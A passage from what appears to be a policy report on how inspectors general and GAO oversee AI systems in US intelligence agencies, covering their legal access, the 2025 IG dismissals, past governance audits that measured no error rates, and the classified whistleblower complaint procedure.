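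The IC IG's account of its own access suggests that, for systems outside the Director's office, it would mostly read what others handed over, or at best watch. The NSA's inspectors may be able to do more, but it is unclear from their general statement about cooperation whether they can run an operational model themselves. Someone would also have to buy computers cleared for the right level of secrecy to run a copy.

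Auditors first need to know which systems exist. The accounting firm that audited the Director's office for 2025 could not find enough evidence to give an opinion on the office's financial statements. One resulting recommendation was to identify all the software the office has for internal use. The purpose was to value the software, and the recommendation may have nothing to do with AI. Still, an office that cannot list its software for its accountants will have trouble listing its AI models for an IG, and the Biden-era requirement to inventory high-impact AI is no longer in force.

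### Reaching the vendor

The 1978 act gives an IG access to material available to the agency. If the agency has no right to see a model's training data, the act's right of access doesn't cover it either, but the IG can subpoena the vendor. Subpoenas cover data in any medium, so in principle an IG could use one to obtain weights, test results and internal emails about known faults.

However, a subpoena can obtain only what already exists. It cannot make a vendor run a new experiment, rebuild a deleted version of a model or explain an old one. If the vendor resists, the IG must ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, and the vendor would probably argue that its weights are trade secrets and that the request is too broad. Secrecy also complicates the demand, since the vendor's staff may lack the clearance to be told which incident the IG is investigating.

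A contract that already requires the vendor to help with investigations is a better tool, especially if it also binds subcontractors, because the company that holds the contract may have built only the platform, while another company built the model inside it. An IG can recommend such a clause but has no power to write it into a contract.

### Recommendations that stay open

The same is true of any other remedy, such as retraining a model, raising a threshold or releasing someone a model wrongly flagged. Besides making recommendations, the office can report serious problems to Congress and refer possible crimes to the Attorney General.

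Agencies sometimes act on recommendations quickly. When the IC IG inspected the Director's emergency unit before the State of the Union address in February 2026, managers accepted all nine recommendations and made several corrections before the speech. But an agency that accepts a recommendation may not carry it out promptly. The NSA accepted every recommendation made in the period its inspectors' report covers, yet more than 240 from that period and earlier years remained open, the oldest from a March 2011 report.

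A recommendation about a model may be moot within months because the agency has replaced the model, while one about office buildings or timesheets may still be useful after years of neglect. Investigations are also slow. Among those that the IC IG closed in the six months to March 2026, one had a case number from 2022 and several had numbers from 2023. An investigation of an AI system that took as long would span several generations of commercial models.

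### What the IC IG has asked Congress for

The office of the IC IG, Christopher Fox, wants secure electronic connections to the agencies' records so that it can use its legal right of direct access in practice. It also wants Congress to let it employ criminal investigators who can execute warrants, make arrests and carry firearms, as other large IG offices do. The office covers about 120,000 people and some $100 billion of programmes.

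Two less dramatic requests from Fox's office could matter more for AI. The office wants power to set binding procedures and deadlines, and to name a lead office where responsibilities overlap. Twelve inspectors general share responsibility for the 18 parts of the intelligence community. If two of them cannot agree on who should investigate something, the question goes to the Director and the head of the department concerned, who may well be responsible for the thing in dispute. Fox's office also wants support for an automated system that would notify it of relevant complaints made to the other IGs. A 2019 law already requires such notification, but the current arrangement depends on manual reports from the few offices that take part. At present, if one employee at each of five agencies complains about the same fault in the same model, the connection may go unnoticed.

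Congress has so far taken up the request for criminal investigators. The House intelligence committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would give the IC IG the same law enforcement powers as the IGs of cabinet departments, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*. Fox supported the proposal in a statement for a closed meeting in June, arguing that such powers could have made his office "the missing institutional safeguard in earlier eras of intelligence abuse". They would certainly help in investigating contract fraud, and perhaps officials who destroy evidence. But the secure connections would help more with an AI audit, because a warrant is poorly suited to finding out how a model behaves.

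The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has no section on law enforcement powers for the IC IG. One section would deny police, subpoena and law enforcement powers to the Director. The ban does not name the IC IG, but because the IC IG works within the Director's office, Congress would be wise to state that the ban does not prevent the IC IG from having law enforcement powers. The Senate bill also has sections on reviewing the use of AI to support targeting and on clearly labelling AI outputs used in that work. If these sections became law, an IG could check whether an agency had followed them. Neither bill is publicly known to fund the secure connections, though the money could be in a classified part.

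### The dismissals of January 2025

An IG's powers are of limited use if the president can dismiss the IG whenever a review becomes inconvenient. The president has always been able to remove an IG for any reason, but the law requires 30 days' notice to Congress. In April 2020 President Trump gave notice that he was removing the IC IG, Michael Atkinson, who had told Congress about a whistleblower's complaint concerning the president's dealings with Ukraine. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring presidents to give detailed, case-specific reasons for a removal.

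On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". The agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Eight of them sued, including DOD's inspector general, Robert Storch. They argued that the president had given Congress neither the notice nor the reasons the law requires, according to the Clearinghouse's summary of *Storch v. Hegseth*. An IG who loses building access during a classified review also loses access to the evidence.

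In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes considered the violation "obvious" (Law & Crime, *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law*) but refused to reinstate the fired inspectors general. She reasoned that the president could have given proper notice and removed them again a month later, and that being unable to work for 30 days "is not irreparable harm" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025). She left open whether they were entitled to back pay or other remedies until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Court decided that case on 29 June 2026, and in July Reyes told both sides to prepare for motions for summary judgment. There seems to be no public report of a final ruling since.

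### Is presidential control required?

The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Slaughter* supplies the main argument for presidential control. The Constitution vests the executive power in one president, so anyone who uses part of that power must answer to the president, who must be free to remove them. Otherwise voters could not hold the president responsible for what the executive branch does. The Court struck down, by six votes to three, the rule that a president could dismiss the commissioners only for cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On this view, inspectors general use the president's power when they subpoena companies and investigate crimes. Supporters of presidential control can also point out that President Reagan dismissed all the inspectors general in 1981 and reappointed some of them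 after protests, and that the institution survived.

But *Slaughter* does not settle the matter for inspectors general. The Court ruled only on the trade commissioners, and the 1978 act never required cause for removing an IG. The president can remove any of them after giving a month's notice and an explanation. The Court's account of executive power also centres on agencies that act against private parties by issuing regulations, deciding cases or suing, whereas IGs mostly examine the government and report on it. The request for arrest powers could weaken this argument, because an IG's office looks more plainly executive the more it resembles a police force.

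Chief Justice Roberts accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, but said it may not "foist those agencies upon the President" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*). Congress already has its own audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which could take on more AI work. But intelligence agencies have long resisted GAO reviews, and GAO has no office inside them.

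The case against presidential control is that an IG who can be dismissed overnight will choose safer subjects. This is hard to prove, because a review that nobody started leaves no record. Fox's report offers some evidence on each side. It emphasises that the office's duties align with the president's priorities and thanks him for his support, but it also tells Congress that the intelligence agencies are slow to give the office what it needs. An IG appointed by Trump can evidently still embarrass an agency, but Atkinson's removal gives reason to doubt that one would challenge a programme the president personally cared about.

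Even inspectors general with secure positions had mixed results in protecting individual rights. In *Protecting Rights from Within?* (2013), the law professor Shirin Sinnar examined IGs' reviews of national security practices after the attacks of 11 September 2001, including the detention of immigrants and the FBI's demands for customer records. The best reviews revealed secret practices in detail and identified violations that no court had considered. But they rarely led to redress for the people harmed or consequences for senior officials, and weaker reviews avoided the hard legal questions. If a model wrongly flagged someone as a suspected terrorist, that person could therefore hope, at best, for a report describing the error and a correction that spared others. Sinnar's cases also come from a period without mass dismissals of IGs, so they may suggest that the office is more effective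 than it is now.

### The position in late 2026

The inspectors general also have a common body, the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency. It sets standards for inspections and investigations, supports IG offices' reviews of one another, and looks into allegations against IGs. The White House budget office withheld the council's money from October 2025, which took the IGs' shared website offline for a time, and later released some of it. In September 2026 the House Oversight Committee advanced a bill that would abolish the council and give the White House authority to oversee IGs, according to American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026). The bill's supporters have a point about the council's record. *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that they cite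 a GAO report that the council often missed requirements when investigating misconduct allegations against IGs. But the bill would put the president's staff in charge of overseeing the people who audit the president's agencies.

An anti-fraud bill that passed the House in June drew similar objections. Many Democrats feared it would give the administration more political influence over IGs (Newhouse 2026, *Anti-fraud overhaul clears House despite Democratic concerns over privacy and IG independence*). In November, *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs* (Lerner 2026) described IGs as caught between the executive's priorities and their statutory independence.

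In October 2026 the federal judge Jesse Furman rejected the argument that the main civil service statute usurps the president's power (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). If higher courts agree, auditors in many IG offices will keep their protection against arbitrary dismissal even where the inspector general has none. The ruling would help staff at intelligence agencies less, because the statute largely excludes employees of the CIA, the NSA and several other agencies.

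Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November (Curlee 2026, *After Good Faith*). Bills not enacted before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and the new majorities seem unlikely to revive the one that would abolish the council. They could order IGs to audit particular AI systems and could hold hearings on the results. A law making IGs harder to remove would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and after *Slaughter* it might not survive in court.

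## What inspectors general have found when they examined AI

The IC IG chose AI as a subject for review in 2019, when the intelligence agencies' inspectors general were already facing "mounting" difficulties with large amounts of data, according to Federal Times' *Here’s how a national intelligence watchdog is improving AI oversight* (2019). Several offices have since published reviews, which mostly cover how agencies manage AI and include very little about how well it works.

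Suppose auditors look into the software that flagged the bakery's van. They could audit governance, using documents and interviews to check whether the agency has a policy on testing such software and enough qualified staff to apply it. They could also check compliance with a particular rule, for example by asking for the test report that the policy requires. But to learn how many harmless vans the software flags, someone has to test the software itself. An agency could follow a sensible policy exactly and still have software that flags every delivery van, because its test images happened to include none.

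### A slow start at the NSA

On 17 August 2020 the DoD inspector general announced an evaluation of how the NSA was bringing AI into signals intelligence, the collection of information from foreign communications and other electronic signals. The office ended the evaluation on 1 July 2021 and restarted it five weeks later, jointly with the NSA's inspector general, according to memos collected in the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Announcement of the Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency Integration* (2021).

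Nextgov's *NSA, DOD Watchdogs Partner to Complete Joint Evaluation* reports that the office considered a joint review a better use of taxpayers' money. That is plausible, since the NSA's inspectors already worked there, though this was also true in August 2020. The question changed slightly between the two evaluations, from how the NSA's work compared with the AI "initiatives" of DOD and the intelligence community to how it compared with their "guidance". Guidance is easier to audit against, because an initiative may be no more than a plan. Both announcements invited managers to suggest changes to the objective. DOD's inspector general makes this offer routinely, but it gives the agency under review some influence over the question.

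The two offices finished in October 2022, 26 months after the first announcement. The public notice, DoD Office of Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives no findings or recommendations. It describes the report as classified but points to a copy in the office's Freedom of Information Act reading room, presumably heavily redacted. OpenAI released ChatGPT six weeks after the report came out, so the evaluators were probably describing an agency that made little use of large language models.

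### Auditing the speed of adoption

In December 2022 Congress told the intelligence agencies to adopt AI and other new technology faster, and gave each agency's inspector general two years to audit the results. These instructions were in the intelligence act for 2023, which passed as part of that year's defence bill. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the DEA’s and FBI’s Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the auditors' three tasks. They had to assess the agency's efforts to acquire and use AI for intelligence work, including whether those efforts followed the Director of National Intelligence's guidance, determine how far the agency had carried out the act's requirements, and identify what was holding adoption back.

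The auditors' questions were poorly suited to finding out whether a model flags innocent people. The point about guidance could still have led them towards testing, because it covered guidance on the evaluation, accuracy and reliability of AI systems. But the Director had not yet issued most of what the act required, so the auditors spent much of their time establishing that agencies were waiting for it.

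The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy’s Integration* (2024) reports that 11 of 13 requirements for the department's intelligence office depended on action by the Director. For the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), 10 of 15 did. The Treasury's auditors counted 23 provisions, 16 of which the Director was supposed to carry out with the agencies' help. Treasury staff could recall the Director's office consulting them about only two. The three audit offices evidently divided up the same act differently, so their totals don't show which agency did best.

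The Department of Energy's auditors credited its intelligence office with meeting one requirement, appointing an official to lead on AI, though their appendix marks a second as complete, delegating authority to sign flexible research agreements. The office had not sent Congress a report, due in June 2023, on its AI work. Its chief information officer had no experience introducing AI and planned to rely on the office's controls for ordinary software. The auditors recommended that the office send the report, seek the money and staff it needed, and train its officials in AI. Management agreed to all three.

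The finding about the chief information officer is the most useful of these for a future reviewer. Ordinary software controls would record that someone had installed a new version of a model, but would not show whether it made more mistakes than the old one.

The auditors worked from documents and interviews, following steps that the IC IG's office supplied, and did not rely on computer-processed data. They also left out the AI that other intelligence agencies pay Energy's national laboratories to develop. The intelligence office itself mostly used AI from elsewhere, so the auditors may have excluded the systems most worth examining.

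Treasury's Office of Inspector General reported in *OIA Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence Capabilities and Faces Barriers* (2025) that the department's intelligence office had no AI. The audit's two findings were that the office sent its report to Congress 33 days late and appointed an official for another task 402 days late. According to the auditors, the report was late because the acting chief information officer thought he was drafting only part of it and learned on the day it was due that he was responsible for all of it. They recommended a written procedure for handling legislative requirements.

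The auditors relied mainly on what staff told them and checked some of it against emails and other documents. This is familiar work for an IG's office, and they did it thoroughly enough to reconstruct who had asked whom to do what. The same skills would help them find out who approved a faulty model, but would not help them measure how often the model was wrong.

The DEA's small intelligence office had one AI tool, built and vetted by another agency, which sorts and summarises foreign reporting on drugs from public sources. The DEA had no plans to acquire more, which the auditors considered a weakness. The office's staff were producing about 800 intelligence products a month without automation, so the auditors recommended that the DEA assess where AI could help. They urged the agency to use more AI without having measured the accuracy of the tool it already had, though they were answering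 the question Congress had put to them and the advice may well have been good.

### The FBI's queue and its suppliers

The auditors had more to examine at the FBI, which has had an AI Ethics Council since November 2021. The council votes on whether each proposed use of AI meets its ethical requirements. To apply, a team describes its system's purpose, benefits and risks, and how it will monitor the system in use. A team that can't satisfy the council must revise its plan or drop the system.

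Between January 2022 and July 2024, the council approved 20 uses, taking 40 days on average. In 2024 the FBI paused all but urgent reviews because the government kept issuing new rules on AI. By that July, 17 proposals had been pending for an average of 173 days, the oldest for 302. The auditors presented the backlog as an obstacle to adoption. A reviewer concerned with safety would also want to know whether any of the 17 systems was already in use.

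The council originally had no authority over AI on national security systems. The FBI ended that exemption in anticipation of Biden's NSM-25. Now that the memorandum is no longer in effect, the requirement that the council review classified AI presumably rests on the FBI's own policy of October 2024, which the bureau can change.

The Justice Department's auditors also learned that the FBI may not know about all the AI it uses, because suppliers can build AI into a product without mentioning it. A software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, could reveal the AI, but few suppliers provide one. FBI staff might therefore use AI that the council has not reviewed and the bureau's inventory does not list, and an auditor who relies on the inventory would miss it.

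One FBI official was also concerned that vendors are not required to have their models' accuracy independently tested. The bureau has partly addressed this by having the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal science agency, test the accuracy of some facial recognition software. The auditors mention this testing but do not give the results.

They made three recommendations to the FBI and two to the DEA, none of which concerns how accurate a system is. They asked both agencies to send Congress their overdue reports. They also asked the FBI to finish surveying its AI needs and to delegate authority for research agreements. The other recommendation to the DEA was the needs assessment.

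### One sentence from the NSA

The NSA's inspectors had to answer the same three questions under the same act. Their public account, in the Office of the Inspector General's report for October 2024 to March 2025, lists the questions and answers them in one sentence. That sentence describes the NSA's AI governance as still evolving and says the agency "could strengthen governance and oversight of AI capabilities". The NSA agreed to the recommendations, but the public list of those still outstanding includes only dates and reference numbers, so outsiders can't tell which concern AI.

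The Justice Department published about thirty pages on the FBI, which it considered to be in the "early stages" of AI integration, and the Treasury published a similar number on an office with no AI. The public learns less about AI at the NSA, which almost certainly uses more of it than either. The NSA has better reasons for secrecy, since a description of a weakness in its systems could help a foreign government evade them.

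Civilian inspectors general have more freedom to publish their findings. In early 2026, the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general warned publicly that the department had no formal way to track the risks to patients from AI chat tools its clinicians were using. This was also a finding about governance, but doctors, patients and members of Congress could read it and ask how the department was responding. If the NSA's inspectors had found a similar gap in an intelligence tool, the public might have seen only the phrase "could strengthen governance."

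### DOD's overdue policies

In 2024, DOD's inspector general set out to examine the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which DOD had formed two years earlier by merging four organisations. The evaluators planned to assess both the office's policymaking and how it bought and developed AI. They dropped the second part because the policy problems seemed to need attention first, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2024). They promised only to consider evaluating the AI products later.

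The deputy secretary of defense had ordered a directive setting out the AI office's powers by June 2022, but it was still a draft in June 2024. A plan for carrying out DOD's 2023 AI strategy was also still a draft. Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed across DOD and a shortage of staff to publish policies. Meanwhile, officials in the AI office and the DOD chief information officer's office were confused about the AI office's responsibilities.

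The evaluators recommended that the AI office finish both tasks. The office neither agreed nor disagreed, but it sent them the completed plan, and they closed that recommendation. They left the other open until DOD published the directive and a more detailed instruction to go with it. This work was useful because an auditor who finds a faulty model needs to know who was responsible for testing it. But the evaluators gave up the part of the evaluation that would have brought them closest to actual AI.

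### What GAO could add

GAO works for Congress, so the Secretary of Defense can't order it to drop a review. A Senate committee asked GAO to examine how DOD was carrying out and overseeing "Responsible AI", the department's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO began the review in September 2024 and published *Artificial Intelligence* on 14 October 2026.

DOD officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. They were still collecting information and thought the total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Each entry is a situation in which DOD uses AI, so it might be a small office tool or a system on the scale of Maven.

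Only three of the ten Responsible AI posts authorised by a 2023 memo were filled in February 2026, Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. One of the ten was for an AI ethicist. Officials did not expect to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation of the AI office, which had lost its direct reporting line to the deputy secretary of defense in August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were incomplete.

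A working council was supposed to help parts of DOD with common problems, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials attributed the gap to other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. During that time, four parts of the department had problems they thought the council could have helped with. Air Force officials, for instance, were designing their own oversight structure and had trouble finding out what others did, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council has met again since but has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets. Two years earlier, DOD's inspector general had found the AI office's responsibilities unclear, so the department seems to have been slow to learn from that review.

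GAO also surveyed ten parts of DOD between June and August 2025, asking each about one use of AI. The ten included two intelligence agencies, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

| Subject | Result among the ten |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
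| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| Requirements for the chosen system that matched the Responsible AI principles | Four had none |
| Continuous monitoring of the system's outputs | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some; four had not |

GAO cautioned that ten cases can't represent the whole department. The respondents were also describing their own programmes, which probably makes the results look too good. That makes the three "don't know" answers rather telling, because the people answering for a military AI system could not tell GAO whether anyone would keep checking its outputs.

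The answer about operational risks is harder to interpret, because an office that has identified no risks may have a harmless system or may not have looked. GAO's figures don't distinguish between the two, and an auditor could do so only by examining the system and the conditions in which people use it.

Two written comments bear on classified AI. The Marine Corps respondent reported that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. If the same was true elsewhere, staff working on classified systems had the least help in checking their own work, which was also the hardest for outsiders to examine. The Air Force respondent complained that companies disclosed too little about the data, algorithms or other characteristics of their proprietary models. The FBI had made a similar complaint about its suppliers.

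GAO recommended that DOD give the council a charter and deal with the programme's staffing needs. DOD agreed to both by email, but this may not lead to quick action. GAO had earlier recommended that DOD set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. DOD partly agreed and drew up a plan in August 2024, but had given GAO no further information by September 2025. GAO now suggests that Congress consider ordering DOD to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

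### Whether anyone measured errors

None of these offices has published an error rate for an AI system it reviewed. The table sorts their findings by what the reviewers examined.

| Review | Paperwork and staffing | Compliance with a rule | Behaviour of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD Office of Inspector General with the NSA's inspector general, 2022 | Classified | Classified, but the stated aim was to compare the NSA's work with guidance | Classified, if examined |
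| DOE Office of Inspector General, 2024 | Too little money, AI expertise and training | One of 13 requirements met; report to Congress overdue | No test reported |
| DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2024 | Queue at the FBI's council; FBI survey of AI needs unfinished | Of five requirements within their control, the FBI met three and the DEA four | No test reported |
| NSA Office of the Inspector General, 2024–25 | Governance could be stronger | Examined, but results not public | Not public, if examined |
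| Treasury Office of Inspector General, 2025 | No written procedure for legislative duties | Two duties carried out late | No AI to test |
| DoD Office of Inspector General, 2024 | Responsibilities unclear | Directive and strategy plan overdue | Dropped from the evaluation |
| GAO, 2026 | Seven of ten posts vacant; council without a charter | 29 of 64 planned tasks unfinished | Survey answers only |

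Starting with governance is defensible. A test result goes out of date when the model changes, but an office with seven vacancies will still be short of people to test the next version. Some of these auditors had almost nothing to test, and Congress had not asked them for error rates.

But governance findings alone can't show that governance works. Nobody outside the FBI knows whether the 20 uses its council approved make fewer mistakes than AI that never went before a council. If they don't, a faster council would add paperwork without improving safety. An IG could find out by testing a few approved systems and comparing the results with what the teams promised in their applications. This would require technical staff and enough test examples for a reliable result, but no new theory of how to audit AI.

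Some classified reviews may have gone further. On 29 June 2026 DOD's inspector general announced a check on whether the department had carried out the recommendations of five earlier reports. The memo, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026), lists the 2024 evaluation of the AI office, two reports on quantum technology and two classified reports that concern AI in use. One classified report, from August 2023, covers how DOD's intelligence agencies use human language technology, software that processes speech and text. The other, from February 2026, covers the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's integration of Maven.

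The Maven evaluation is the only review here whose title names a particular AI system. The evaluators may have counted how often the software mistakes one object for another, or they may have examined only budgets and responsibilities, since "integration" could mean either. Its place on the list implies that some of its recommendations were still open in June. The new evaluation will establish the status of those recommendations. Inspectors can do this largely from documents, unless a recommendation was about performance.

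The Intelligence Community Inspector General has to ask other agencies for most of their records. The office's public report of May 2026 listed 12 ongoing projects. None of their titles mentions AI, but some of them could still cover it, and the classified version of the report may list other projects.

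## How a classified complaint travels from an employee to Congress

People who use a model every day may notice that it is often wrong, which auditors who read policies and staffing plans may never learn. Suppose an analyst at an intelligence agency sees that the software that flagged the bakery's van wrongly flags other delivery vans every week, and that her managers have stopped recording the mistakes. She can tell a supervisor or her agency's IG. If she also wants to tell Congress, the usual route for classified information is the procedure in the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998.

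### From complaint to committee

*Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024) traces how Congress has amended the procedure since then. Employees and contractors of all 18 parts of the intelligence community may use it, though it is less clear which of an AI vendor's staff count as contractors. A complainant files the complaint with an IG and must intend it for Congress.

The complaint has to raise an "urgent concern", which does not have to be an emergency. The main definition is a "serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or executive order, or deficiency" in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. Lying to Congress about such an activity or deliberately withholding an important fact about it also qualifies, as does retaliating against someone who reported an urgent concern.

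The definition excludes differences of opinion about public policy. An analyst who thinks software should never pick out vehicles for soldiers to stop has a policy disagreement. If she can show that her agency skipped a test its own rules require, she can report a violation. A complaint that the alert threshold is too low is harder to classify. Her managers could call the threshold a judgement about acceptable risk, while she could call it a serious deficiency, which the definition covers even if nobody broke a rule. Because NSPM-11 removed the government-wide testing requirements, more complaints about AI are likely to be hard to classify in this way.

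Until recently, an urgent concern also had to involve classified information and, if it went to the IC IG, fall within the Director of National Intelligence's responsibility. Congress dropped both conditions in the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023, but *What Should I Report?*, a guidance page for employees from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), still gives the older, narrower definition.

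The IG has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the IG sends it to the agency head or, in the IC IG's case, the Director, who has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees with any comments. A credible complaint should reach Congress within three weeks.

If the IG does not find the complaint credible, the employee may still take it to the committees. She must first notify the agency's head or the Director through the IG, then follow that official's direction on how to contact the committees securely. The law sets no deadline for that direction. In the meantime, she may tell a committee's members or staff that she has complained and when, but not what the complaint contains. The IG must tell her about each action on her complaint within three days, and she cannot ask a court to review those actions.

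A complaint may be about the official who has to forward it. Under the statutes for the CIA's and other agencies' IGs, an agency head with a conflict of interest returns the complaint to the IG, who sends it to the Director of National Intelligence or, for DOD's intelligence agencies, to the Secretary of Defense. The IC IG's statute seems to have no equivalent for a complaint about the Director of National Intelligence.

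The IC IG's office and DeVine also appear to disagree about who may go to Congress. The office's flowchart shows the process ending if a complaint does not meet the definition of an urgent concern. A complaint that meets the definition but does not appear credible can still go to the committees. DeVine reads the 1998 act as letting employees inform the committees even when their complaint is not an urgent concern. Michael Atkinson, as IC IG, wrote in 2019 that past Directors had allowed such complaints to go to the committees. The disagreement matters because recent complaints have mostly failed on the definition or on eligibility.

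### Seven complaints in six months

The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (IC IG) reports that its hotline handled 1,177 new contacts between October 2025 and March 2026, of which 318 were complaints. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence accounted for 111 of the complaints and private citizens for 101. Only 17 came from the NSA and 14 from the CIA, whose employees can also complain to their own agencies' IGs.

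Seven people submitted their complaints as urgent concerns. The office found none of them both urgent and credible, and sent none to Congress.

| Allegation | Outcome | Published reason |
|---|---|---|
| A former employee told a subordinate to collect intelligence on people in the US or Americans abroad | Not urgent | No collection took place; witnesses contradicted the complainant; no records supported the claim |
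| A defence contractor used top secret information in products it sold to foreign militaries as "open-source intelligence" | Ineligible | The complainant's employer was not part of the intelligence community |
| An officer wrongly refused to convene a panel to review a retaliation claim | Ineligible | The complainant, a former intelligence employee, lacked standing; no further explanation |
| Employees used their authority arbitrarily | Not urgent | No first-hand knowledge of officials' intent; speculation about motives; no documents or corroborating witnesses |
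| An employee abused authority and misused intelligence functions | Withdrawn | The complainant no longer intended to report to Congress |
| An equal employment office mishandled a complaint and disclosed protected information | Not urgent | An individual employment grievance, not an intelligence activity |
| Not published | Open | None yet |

The office referred the rejected allegation about the defence contractor to DOD's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies. The office is still reviewing the complaint that the employee withdrew.

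Most of the published reasons for rejection are sensible. The analyst could reduce the risk of rejection by reporting how many vans the software flagged and leaving out her theory about why managers tolerated it. She may know the count firsthand, but she is unlikely to know what test results her managers saw or what they intended.

A lack of documents is a weaker reason to reject a complaint, because the agency usually holds the documents. Fox, the current IC IG, gave the House intelligence committee an example in his *Statement for the Record* (2026). In January 2026 someone complained about an intelligence agency's investigation of staff in the Director's office. Fox asked the agency for its records, and one of his investigators asked the agency's own IG whether it was looking into the matter. That IG's office replied that it knew of no "responsive documents", although it had begun its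 review eight days earlier. On the fourteenth day Fox had to decide on the complaint, but he was not confident that the investigators had the necessary evidence.

This may be the complaint in the table about arbitrary use of authority, since the office received further evidence on that one after the 14 days, but Fox does not identify it. A complaint about a model would be at least as hard to assess in 14 days. The office would need to get the logs, find someone who understands them and perhaps persuade the agency to run a test.

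Fox also reported that the office had received 52 urgent concern complaints over five fiscal years and that its past handling of them suffered from "systemic delays".

### Protection from retaliation

The 1998 act did not forbid retaliation, despite its name. President Obama issued the first specific protections in 2012 in Presidential Policy Directive 19, and Congress put them into law two years later. The main provision, 50 U.S.C. 3234, forbids an agency to dismiss, demote, transfer or otherwise penalise an employee for a protected disclosure. A companion provision covers security clearances, which can matter more because most intelligence staff cannot do their jobs without a clearance. Congress extended both protections to contractors in 2018. A separate statute covers members of the armed forces. Section 3234 does not cover the FBI's intelligence staff, but the clearance provision does.

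These protections cover more disclosures than the urgent concern procedure does. The analyst needs only a reasonable belief that her information points to a broken law or rule, bad management, serious waste of money, misuse of official power or a real and identifiable threat to the public's health or safety. She may disclose it to a supervisor in her chain of command, the agency's head, the Director, an IG or a member of a congressional intelligence committee. So the law can protect her even if the IG decides that her complaint is not an urgent concern.

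Enforcement is weaker. DeVine explains that in a dispute over a clearance, the agency can win by showing that it would more likely than not have made the same decision anyway, and the employee cannot take the matter to court. An IG who finds retaliation can recommend a remedy, but the agency's head only has to consider it.

An employee who has exhausted the agency's process can ask the IC IG for an external review by a three-member panel. The IC IG chairs the panel and may decline to convene one. A panel has 180 days to finish, and the agency may also reject the panel's recommendation. In the six months to March 2026, the IC IG's office received five new requests, closed three and had 28 under evaluation, with one more waiting for panel members. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take more than four years, even with no new requests. Fox moved the work to the office's lawyers in February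 2026, partly to speed it up.

The office also finished six investigations of alleged retaliation in that period and partly substantiated one. Two of the others came from CIA employees who alleged retaliation for, among other things, using the urgent concern procedure. These results could mean that retaliation is rare or that it is hard to prove, and the public summaries are too short to tell which.

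An IG may not reveal an employee's name without consent unless disclosure is unavoidable in the investigation or a Justice Department official needs the name to decide whether to prosecute. This duty binds only the IG, not a journalist or a member of Congress who learns the name.

The employee may also want a lawyer, who needs a clearance to discuss classified details. The Trump administration revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, who represents whistleblowers. In December 2025 Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to restore it and called the revocation "retribution", according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid’s Clearance* (2025). The administration appealed in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Appeals Revival of Whistleblower Lawyer’s Clearance* (2026).

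None of these protections covers someone who gives classified information to the press. The Freedom of the Press Foundation warns that prosecutors can charge that person under the Espionage Act, the main federal law against disclosing defence secrets. Congress also excluded intelligence staff from the 1989 act that can protect other federal employees who give journalists unclassified information. When Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked classified documents in 2013, he argued that the official channels did not protect contractors. Contractors could already use the complaint procedure, but the protections against retaliation did not extend to them until 2018.

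The IC IG receives whistleblowers' complaints and also coordinates leak inquiries. A 2017 directive requires intelligence agencies to notify it within seven business days of opening an inquiry into a suspected leak. This arrangement has good administrative reasons, but it may worry an employee who is considering calling the hotline.

### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

In August 2019 an intelligence employee complained about a phone call between President Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The complaint alleged that Trump had pressed Zelensky to investigate Joe Biden, then a candidate for president, and Biden's son. Atkinson found within the 14 days that the complaint appeared credible and was an urgent concern. He reasoned that soliciting foreign interference in an election bore on intelligence activities because protecting elections was one of the intelligence community's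 priorities.

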